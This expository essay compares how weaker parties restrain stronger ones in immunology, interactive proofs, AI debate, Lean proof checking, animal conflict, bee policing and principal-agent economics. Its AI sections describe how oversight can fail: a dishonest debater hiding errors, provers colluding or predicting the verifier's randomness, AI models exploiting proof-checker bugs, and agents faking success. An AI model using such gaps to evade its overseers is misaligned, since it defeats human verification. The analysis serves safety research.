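HIV also infects and destroys helper T cells, which several layers of the immune system depend on. B cells need them to improve their antibodies, and they support the T cells that kill infected cells. As helper T cells run out, microbes that a healthy person would hardly notice become deadly. HIV can lie dormant in long-lived cells, where neither the immune system nor the drugs can remove it. Without treatment, AIDS typically develops after about ten years. By then the patient has usually had plenty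 of time to infect others, so the patient's eventual death does little to limit the spread of HIV.

### Diseases new to a population

A disease can be most dangerous when it first reaches a population. After 1492, smallpox and measles, along with war and enslavement, killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas. The effect was better measured in Australia, which released the myxoma virus in 1950 to reduce its rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. But the survivors bred, and within a decade a strain that had killed about 90% of rabbits was killing only about a quarter. The virus had also become milder, since a rabbit that dies quickly has less time to pass it on.

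Brockhurst and colleagues expect new encounters like this to put strong pressure on both sides. They mention a human gene associated with resistance to tuberculosis, which spread after people began to live in cities. The gene shows some of the strongest signs of selection in the human lineage.

The rabbits' defences were reliable only in the sense that enough rabbits survived to keep the population going. Natural selection cannot secure more than that, and its success depends heavily on population size. A disease that kills 99.8% of a million animals leaves 2,000 survivors, from which the population may well recover, but in a population of 500 it leaves one. Even large populations may not survive. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has spread around the world and probably wiped out about 90 species.

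### Attacks on the body itself

Random receptors sometimes fit the body's own molecules. The body removes many of the cells that carry these receptors, but *Regulation of germinal center B‐cell differentiation* notes that some remain among the B cells circulating in the blood. They can contribute to autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes, for example, it destroys the cells that make insulin. Between 5% and 10% of people have an autoimmune disease.

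The body could avoid more of these attacks by removing every cell whose receptors bound even weakly to its own molecules. But many useful receptors do this, and losing them all would leave gaps in the defence. Microbes that resembled the body's own tissues would then be the hardest to detect, and natural selection would favour them. Some autoimmune disease is therefore probably unavoidable in a system that has to be ready for almost anything.

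### Cancer has to start again

In cancer, the fast-evolving opponent comes from the body's own cells. A person's cells divide about 10 quadrillion times in a lifetime, and a mutation in any of those divisions may help a cell multiply when it should not. That cell's descendants then compete and evolve like microbes.

The body has several controls against this. Cells repair their DNA, most can divide only a limited number of times, and badly damaged cells kill themselves. Immune cells destroy some of the abnormal cells that remain. A tumour usually needs several mutations to get past these controls. Large animals have more cells that could become cancerous, but they seem to have evolved stronger controls. Elephants are no more prone to cancer than people. They have about 20 copies of a gene that helps damaged cells kill themselves, whereas humans have one.

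Queller and Strassmann point to another advantage the body has over cancer. A flu virus inherits adaptations that worked in its previous hosts, but a new tumour descends from normal body cells and has to evolve its adaptations from scratch. These normally die with the patient, while the body's controls have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Even so, cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, mostly among older people. Natural selection does little to protect them, because most have already had their children.

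A few cancers have escaped this limit. In 1996 a photographer noticed Tasmanian devils with large facial tumours. Devils bite one another's faces when they fight, and the tumour cells themselves pass between animals through the bites. The cancer therefore does not have to start again in each animal, and it has killed well over half of the wild devils.

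## From 1985: weak verifiers and powerful provers

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. In 1985, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended this idea to claims that may have no short, easily checked answer. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

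### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, like the stations on a railway map. Two graphs have the same shape if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs have the same shape by supplying the right renaming. Showing that they differ is much harder, because a graph with 100 points has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible renamings, and every one of them must fail.

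Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this soon after 1985:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames all of its stations at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ in shape, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful prover can work out which. If they have the same shape, the scrambled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Its chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

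More computing power does not improve those odds, because the message contains no information about the coin toss. Repetition also favours the weaker verifier, which has to catch a lying prover only once. The prover learns nothing useful from earlier rounds because each toss is new.

The guarantee depends on the verifier's randomness staying private. If the prover can see the coin, it will pass every round. The same happens if the verifier's "random" choices come from a program that the prover can predict, and a more capable prover is more likely to spot the pattern. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the verifier reveals each random choice immediately, but the prover must still be unable to predict the choices.

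### Catching a false total

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by several others to prove that every problem in a very large class called PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if the time needed grows exponentially. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

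The main technique forces a lying prover to tell further lies until the verifier can check one directly. Suppose a prover claims that *x* + 2*xy* adds up to 5 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in *x*, with the two cases for *y* already added together. The true formula is 4*x*. But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover has to send a false formula, such as 3*x* + 1, whose values add up to 5.
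2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 10. The false formula gives 31 and the true one gives 40. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier has at most a 1 in 101 chance of picking a number at which they agree.
3. The prover now has to defend 31 as the total for *x* = 10. It sends a false formula in *y*, such as 11*y* + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 87. The verifier works out *x* + 2*xy* for *x* = 10 and *y* = 7, gets 150, and rejects the claim.

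Adding up the four cases directly would have been quicker. But with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases, too many for the verifier to add up, and it can still check the total in only 100 such rounds.

### Questioning two provers separately

The verifier can check even more claims with two provers who cannot communicate, as detectives learn more by interviewing two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose the provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both countries. It then asks the second prover for the colour of one of them.

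The second prover does not know which border the verifier picked, so it cannot adjust its answer. In effect, it has to stick to one colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the provers in each round, and after 2,800 rounds they have about a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

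László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that two such provers can convince a verifier of any true claim in a class called NEXP, where even writing down the evidence may take exponentially long. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they can be identical copies of one system, but they must be unable to communicate during the questioning. Someone has to enforce this separation, which OpenAI failed to do with its supposedly separate agents in 2026.

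Human judgement creates a different problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box, which gives verdicts without showing how it reached them. The example with *x* and *y* suggests why. The claim was only about the values 0 and 1, but the verifier caught the lie by working out the formula at 10 and 7. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but that judgement has no formula that a verifier could work out at values such as 10.

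### Debate between two AI systems

A judge can get round this by having two powerful systems argue against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Each system wins only if the other loses, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

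Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a simple algorithm to work out what such a judge could settle. The answer depends on how many statements it hears:

| Statements before the verdict | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | Those it can answer alone |
| 1 | Those with evidence it can check |
| 2 | Those where a proposal has to survive any single objection |
| A number that grows with the size of the question | All of PSPACE |

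Their theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge with limited computing time can reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024. There are actually 172, of which 97 are below 512 and 75 above. Alice has to say how many are in each half, and at least one of her figures must be wrong. The other debater, Bob, says which one. She then has to split that half in the same way, and after ten splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one split, so the judge could settle a dispute about how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 splits.

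A single prover can already convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, so adding a second system doesn't extend the range of problems that can be checked. Debate's advantage is that it also works when the last step is a human judgement. The judge needs to understand only the final point of disagreement and can be far less capable than either debater.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. They have to compete rather than collude. The judge has to get the final point right, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they wanted to hear. They also treated their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as one only experiments could settle. Debate therefore makes the capability gap between the judge and the debaters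 matter less, but the gap between the two debaters matters a great deal, because if the honest debater is much weaker than the liar, the judge may never learn what is wrong.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate (2026)* argues that any theory of this kind of supervision should centre on learning. That would address a weakness in the 2018 theorem, which describes perfect debaters without showing that training can produce them.

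### Errors that neither side can find

Even an equally capable ally may not be enough. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A quick test can show that an enormous number is not prime without revealing its divisors, and there is no known fast way to find them. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual divisor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If only one is false each round, he has a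 10% chance of picking it, and Alice then splits the range he picked into ten more. After six rounds, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the range he picked contains a divisor.

Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either. She can win by turning an easy question into hard ones, even if she is no more capable than Bob. In this case Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test instead, but in other cases the debaters may be confident for reasons that the judge cannot check. Making both debaters more capable does not necessarily help, because Alice can pick harder questions.

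The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then point to a step that is wrong. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the version that another AI system can judge is short.

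### Putting probabilities on the claims

The 2025 paper keeps the splitting, but Bob now estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right, and the reward is proportional to Bob's error.

Alice gains little by hiding an error that she cannot find herself. Suppose she makes ten claims, and she and Bob both know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten more and hides the possible error again, he can give each a 99% chance, and his estimate for a true one is off by only one point.

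Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's rewards low using an amount of computing they call comparable to hers. This holds only if she splits each claim into a few parts, because their bound on his computing contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice is guaranteed to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. The paper measures this with a number ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of those eight, picked at random, are flawed and really point the other way, the majority disappears. Each of the eight has a 25% chance of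 being flawed, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If that step is picked at random, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

The method therefore suits arguments that draw on a lot of independent evidence much better than long chains of reasoning. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe, like the cautious monitor that refuses any program it cannot prove harmless. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper, so training on deep debates would have to pick up a very faint signal. With *d* levels of splitting, the reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 5.

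Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, instead asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of *s* elementary logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion, so making the computation a thousand times larger adds only ten bits. This is encouraging for supervisors with little time, but the limit does not measure how hard those bits are to judge.

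Two other papers continue this work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate (2026)* aims for debates that settle many kinds of problem with few human judgements. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate (2026)*, one system states the probability of each next step in a computation, another cross-examines it, and the judge rules on a disputed claim. Both papers represent human judgement as an oracle, which answers individual questions and cannot be influenced by the debaters. The results do not apply if a persuasive debater can change how people answer.

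### Checking proofs by computer

An early version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed. Mathematicians can rule out such mistakes with a proof assistant, software that checks a proof written in a formal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used one called Lean to check the proof of a main theorem in their 2023 paper.

People who use Lean have to trust a small part of it, a program that checks proofs. The program has a fixed set of rules, one of which lets it conclude B from "A" and "if A, then B". It accepts a proof only if every step follows one of the rules. Checking the steps takes no insight into why the proof works, so in principle the checker is as reliable with a brilliant author as with a mediocre one. Unlike the graph test, it needs neither secret coin tosses nor a conversation. But the author has to supply every step,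 and the checker has to go through them all.

That used to take a lot of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That proof has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days. Just reading it, without checking anything, would take a person about 15 months at one line a second for eight hours a day.

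Specialists now accept results on this basis. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about flat-sided shapes, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. It held that the length of the shortest path along the edges between any two corners never grows faster than some fixed power of the numbers of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof produced by AI. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. An AI system told her that the smallest counterexample it constructs has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, so nobody could have checked the result by building the shape and counting its edges.

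The checker is still software, and a stronger prover may be better at finding its bugs. In July 2026, Lean's checker accepted a false proof produced with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix an hour after the bug report. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such bugs that year, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen a model exploit one to avoid writing a real proof unless somebody had asked it to.

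Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, much as the seL4 operating-system kernel comes with a proof that it follows its specification. AI models wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's original checker verified the proof. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People still have to trust the set theory behind con-leche's proof, and the compiler and other software that the checker relies on. To reduce the risk from faults in that software, Breitner produced a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share them.

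In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, points out that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but the authority is a fairly small program that other people can inspect and run, rather than the system that produced the proof. Running it can still be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem independently. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores from Anthropic itself.

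### Proving the right statement

The checker shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false in Lean. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

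People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the checker will accept its proof. People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the original. Of 290 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, while the code proves one of its corollaries.

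Reading a theorem's statement is usually much easier than reading its proof, but it can still be hard. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's reviewer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it. In such cases the weaker party starts to fall behind as its provers improve, because they can take on theorems whose statements are too long for most people to check.

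AI systems often write a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translate it into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof, so checking one does not verify the other. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it. The Lean proof is still enough to establish the theorem if the formal statement is right. The paper also proves that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with the halting-problem argument against containment, this rules out a method that works for every text, but mathematicians need to compare particular ones.

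Many of the tasks people want to give AI have no formal statement. A proof assistant could confirm that the payment formula in a contract never produces a negative amount, but not that the contract is fair or says what both sides intended. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Somebody who knows what the parties wanted has to notice that kind of error, or at least recognise it when another AI system points it out.

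## From 1988: groups and institutions that restrain stronger members

In animal and human societies, the weaker parties often outnumber the stronger one and can sometimes restrain it together. How much their numbers help depends on how many of them can act at once.

### Lanchester's two laws

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 how numbers trade off against quality in battle. If the fighting consists of duels, spare soldiers have to wait their turn, and a side's strength is the quality of its soldiers multiplied by their number, which is the linear law. If everybody can attack at once, the larger side benefits twice, because it makes more attacks and each of its soldiers faces a smaller share of the enemy's. A side's strength is then quality multiplied by the square of its number, which is the square law.

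To see where the square comes from, suppose one side has *m* soldiers who each put *a* enemies out of action per minute, and the other has *n* soldiers who each manage *b*. Then

d*m*/d*t* = −*bn* and d*n*/d*t* = −*am*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *am* d*m* = *bn* d*n*, so the difference *am*² − *bn*² stays constant throughout the battle. If *am*² starts larger than *bn*², the first side still has soldiers left when the second has none.

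| Stronger side's advantage in quality | Numbers needed to match it in duels | Numbers needed if all can engage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 9 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |

Under the square law, three times the numbers therefore offset nine times the quality. As the gap in quality grows, a weaker side can keep up by adding far fewer members than it would need in duels, but it still has to keep adding them.

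Ganging up is also fairly safe. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) considers a side that outnumbers equally skilled opponents three to one and fights until no opponents are left. Each of its members has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law, but only about 1 in 18 under the square law. The lower risk makes it easier to persuade people to join in.

Which law applies can depend on the terrain. In 1866, Crazy Horse and 2,000 warriors surrounded 81 US cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year he led 1,000 warriors against 26 soldiers and a few civilians and had to withdraw. His men had come up a narrow ravine, where those in front blocked the shots of those behind, while several soldiers at a time could fire at whoever was in the lead.

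### How well the laws fit real fights

Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for the square law from human battles "scant". Most results come closer to the linear law, because the smaller side can usually find cover or narrow ground. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law predicted German losses at the Battle of Kursk worse than a plain average did, though it did better on Iwo Jima. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel of the Mana* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which the attackers' casualties rose as the 0.685 power of the ratio of attackers to defenders. By that formula, tripling the attackers roughly doubles their casualties. Each attacker is still safer, but the square law predicts that total casualties should fall.

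Studies of animals support the laws somewhat more. In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks found that a model based on the square law predicted when wild chimpanzees would enter a contest with strangers. The model implied that they should do so only if they outnumbered the other side by about one and a half to one. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022) found that the larger army had an advantage in staged battles between termite colonies, but less than the square law predicts. The advantage also had a different cause, since each termite killed more effectively with nestmates nearby.

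The best test of the effect of terrain also comes from insects. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Ant warfare*, put 20 Australian meat ants against up to 200 Argentine ants, which are so much smaller that they lose every duel. Fewer meat ants died when narrow wooden strips on the floor stopped the Argentine ants from surrounding them. The same pattern appeared in a video game, where a small force of knights could beat at most 50 weaker swordsmen in the open, but nine knights could kill up to 70 on a map full of obstacles.

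Greater numbers also help only if the group can bring its members together. In *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups. Larger groups won more often in 25 studies, seven found no effect of size, and smaller groups won more often in one, on vervet monkeys. In the team's own observations of vervets, larger groups spread out further while feeding, and the more scattered group was less likely to win, which may explain that result.

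Some members may also stay out of the fight and let others take the risk. Green, Briffa and Cant, in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests*, describe how the Turkana, herders in East Africa, use severe beatings and fines to punish warriors who desert or show cowardice on a raid. A group that wants to use its numbers against a stronger opponent may therefore first have to control its own members.

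### Bees that eat one another's eggs

Honeybees control their members without a leader or plan. Worker bees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Each worker would pass on more of her genes by raising her own sons than by raising the queen's. In 1988, the biologist Francis Ratnieks showed why other workers should stop her from reproducing.

A son carries a copy of any given gene of his mother's with a probability of 0.5. For a worker's brother, a son of the queen, the probability is 0.25. For a nephew, it is 0.375 if his mother is the worker's full sister and 0.125 if she is a half-sister. If the queen has mated equally with *k* males, the average for nephews is

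0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons (her nephews) is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons (her brothers), so she should prefer nephews. With two mates, both figures are 0.25 and she should have no preference. A honeybee queen usually mates with 10 or more males, which lowers a worker's relatedness to nephews to 0.15 or less. Each worker then does best by laying eggs herself and destroying other workers' eggs. Because they all destroy each other's eggs, hardly any gain from laying their own.

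Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, confirmed that workers selectively remove eggs laid by other workers, and fewer than 1 in 100 of these eggs survive to develop. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, then measured how often workers lay eggs. He used an enzyme that differed between queens and most of their workers to identify whether a queen or a worker had laid each of 1,950 male eggs. He also placed 92 worker-laid eggs in colonies to see how fast they disappeared. About 2.6% of the remaining eggs disappeared each minute, so half were gone within 27 minutes. Allowing for eggs that had disappeared before he could collect them, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, though only about 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son.

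Policing also seems to reduce attempts to lay eggs. Visscher estimated that only about 1 worker in 10,000 was laying, or three or four in a colony of 35,000. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective. *When Resistance Is Useless* explains this with models in which natural selection stops favouring egg-laying once other workers destroy most of the eggs, and calls the result "acquiescence".

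Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts Ratnieks's explanation with the possibility that workers police because egg-laying makes the colony less efficient. It compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that relatedness did not predict who produced the males. Under either explanation, policing is easy for each worker, because she can eat an egg without help and does not have to fight the bee that laid it.

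But she has to recognise the egg. Workers can't tell a worker's larva from a queen's, so an egg that survives long enough to hatch is safe. In 1990, South African beekeepers moved Cape honeybees into the range of another subspecies. Cape workers can lay eggs that develop into females, and these eggs largely escape policing. The descendants of a single worker have since spread as parasites and destroyed tens of thousands of colonies. Ordinary laying workers are no more capable than the bees that police them, so the system's success is weak evidence about large gaps in capability. Being better at one thing, getting their eggs accepted, was enough for the Cape bees to escape control.

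### The parliament of genes

Genes within one body can also conflict. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism. A gene normally has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. In house mice, one such element, the *t* haplotype, disables sperm that lack it and so reaches 90% or more of a male carrier's young.

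In the 1970s, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared an animal's genes to a parliament that unites against a member who harms the rest. If a selfish gene makes the animal less fertile, nearly all its other genes are passed on less often, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses the selfish gene will tend to spread, without any coordination among the genes. Having more genes gives such a mutation more chances to arise. If each of 20,000 genes had a one-in-a-million chance per generation of producing a suppressor somewhere in the population, one would appear about every 50 generations.

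*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* tested the idea with mathematical models and simulations. The more a selfish gene harms the organism, the faster its suppressor spreads. Genes that do little harm may escape suppression. Natural selection also tends to favour selfish genes that distort more strongly, which makes their suppression more likely. Selfish genes can't anticipate suppression and limit their distortion to avoid it.

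Suppression can be very fast. In 2001, only about 1% of the blue moon butterflies on the Samoan island of Savaii were male, because a bacterium that mothers pass on in their eggs was killing male embryos. By 2006, roughly ten generations later, a suppressor in the butterflies' own genes had spread and about 40% were male.

Queller and Strassmann note that a suppressed selfish gene can become active again if its species crosses with one that has neither the gene nor its suppressor, because some offspring may inherit the gene without the suppressor. The majority of genes also does not always find a complete remedy, and the *t* haplotype has persisted in mice for more than a million years. But the majority has one great advantage, because a selfish gene depends on the same body as the other genes and is lost with its carriers if it kills them before they breed.

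### Foragers who hold down the strong

Chimpanzee groups usually have a dominant male who takes more than his share of food and mates, but many human forager groups do not. In 1993, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed that these foragers deliberately prevent anyone from becoming dominant. He surveyed published accounts of 48 small societies and found that ordinary members acted together to control anyone who tried to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates its would-be leaders.

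Members usually start by criticizing and ridiculing a man who tries to dominate them. If that fails, they may ignore his orders, depose him, move away without him or throw him out. As a last resort, they kill him. Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, described how people belittled a good hunter's kill to stop him from thinking of himself as a chief. He also recorded how a community killed a man who had killed at least two people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows until he looked "like a porcupine". After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that they all shared responsibility.

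Critics have questioned how much of this involves a united group. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued in 1994 that people may simply resist being dominated themselves, which can keep a group fairly equal without a coalition. James Woodburn had earlier emphasised practical conditions among foragers who store little food. Nearly everyone can find something to eat, has access to deadly weapons and can leave, so a bully has little power over them. Many of these societies are also less equal than the word "egalitarian" implies, since men often have more power than women. And because Boehm collected examples of people restraining the strong, his survey doesn't show how often such attempts failed.

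Even in Boehm's account, the physical gap is small. The strongest man in a band may be twice as strong as an average one, but he has to sleep, and a poisoned arrow kills him as easily as anyone else. The others can also talk and agree on a plan while he is away. These conditions strongly favor the weaker side, and they might not hold if the gap were larger. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (2018) varied the power gap between individuals in a model of how punishment evolves. When individuals had similar power, the group policed itself and stayed fairly equal. But when some were much more powerful, they could punish others while escaping punishment, and a selfish minority kept everyone else cooperating for its own benefit.

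### Hiring somebody who knows more

People often deliberately give power to someone more capable. Economists call the person who delegates the "principal" and the person who does the work the "agent". The principal–agent problem arises when the agent wants something different from the principal and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does.

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager to open a second branch, which will earn her £1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The branch has an 80% chance of success if he works hard and a 40% chance if he doesn't. He would want £60 to work hard. He has no other job offer, and she can't fine him. If she could see how hard he worked, she would pay him £60 to do so and keep £740 on average.

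Since she can't see this, she offers a bonus of *b* if the branch succeeds. He will work hard only if

0.8*b* − 60 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which means a bonus of at least £150. She then pays £120 on average, twice what his effort costs him. The extra £60 is called an agency rent, and he earns it because he knows something that she does not.

Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose she pays for an inspection that catches him half the time if he is slacking, and he loses the bonus if caught. His chance of getting the bonus if he slacks falls from 40% to 20%, so a bonus of £100 is enough.

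| Arrangement | Does he work hard? | His average pay | What she keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can see his effort | yes | £60 | £740 |
| No bonus | no | £0 | £400 |
| Bonus of £150 | yes | £120 | £680 |
| Bonus of £100 with inspection | yes | £80 | £720, less the cost of inspection |

She can get good work from him without knowing how to run a branch, but she has to recognise success. Suppose there is no inspection, and he learns to make a failed branch look successful until after she has paid him, which costs him £10. On average, he then gets *b* − 62 if he works hard and fakes success when necessary, and *b* − 6 if he slacks and fakes it. Slacking leaves him £56 better off whatever the bonus, so offering more money no longer helps.

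Both tools work when the principal can measure the right thing. Edward Lazear studied an American company that began paying its windscreen fitters for each windscreen rather than by the hour. Output per worker rose by 44%, and about half of the increase came from individual workers doing more. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied village schools in India where teachers had to photograph themselves with their pupils using tamper-proof cameras, and were paid according to the days they attended. Teachers were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in similar schools. Checking the dates on the photographs required no knowledge of teaching. Measures are less useful when the agent can manipulate them. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators in Chicago cheated on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

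*AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem* extends this kind of contract to agents of increasing capability. In its analysis, monitoring becomes more expensive and less effective as the agent improves, and incentives become limited as the agent's alternatives improve. One alternative for the shop manager is theft. If he could take the whole £1,000 and disappear, no bonus that left the owner any money would be enough to stop him. She relies on courts and police to deter him, and these are much stronger than he is.

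### Armies and guards

Civilian control of the military is a clear case of a party with less force constraining one with more, because soldiers have most of the weapons and a government cannot rely on the police to arrest its own army. This control often fails. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, not all of them by soldiers, and about half succeeded.

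The people closest to a ruler can be the most dangerous. Rome's Praetorian Guard existed to protect the emperor, but its officers helped to kill Caligula in AD 41. In 193, guardsmen murdered Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because the boys had no local families to favour. The Mamluks took power in 1250 and kept it for more than 250 years. In July 2023, the head of Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president he was supposed to protect.

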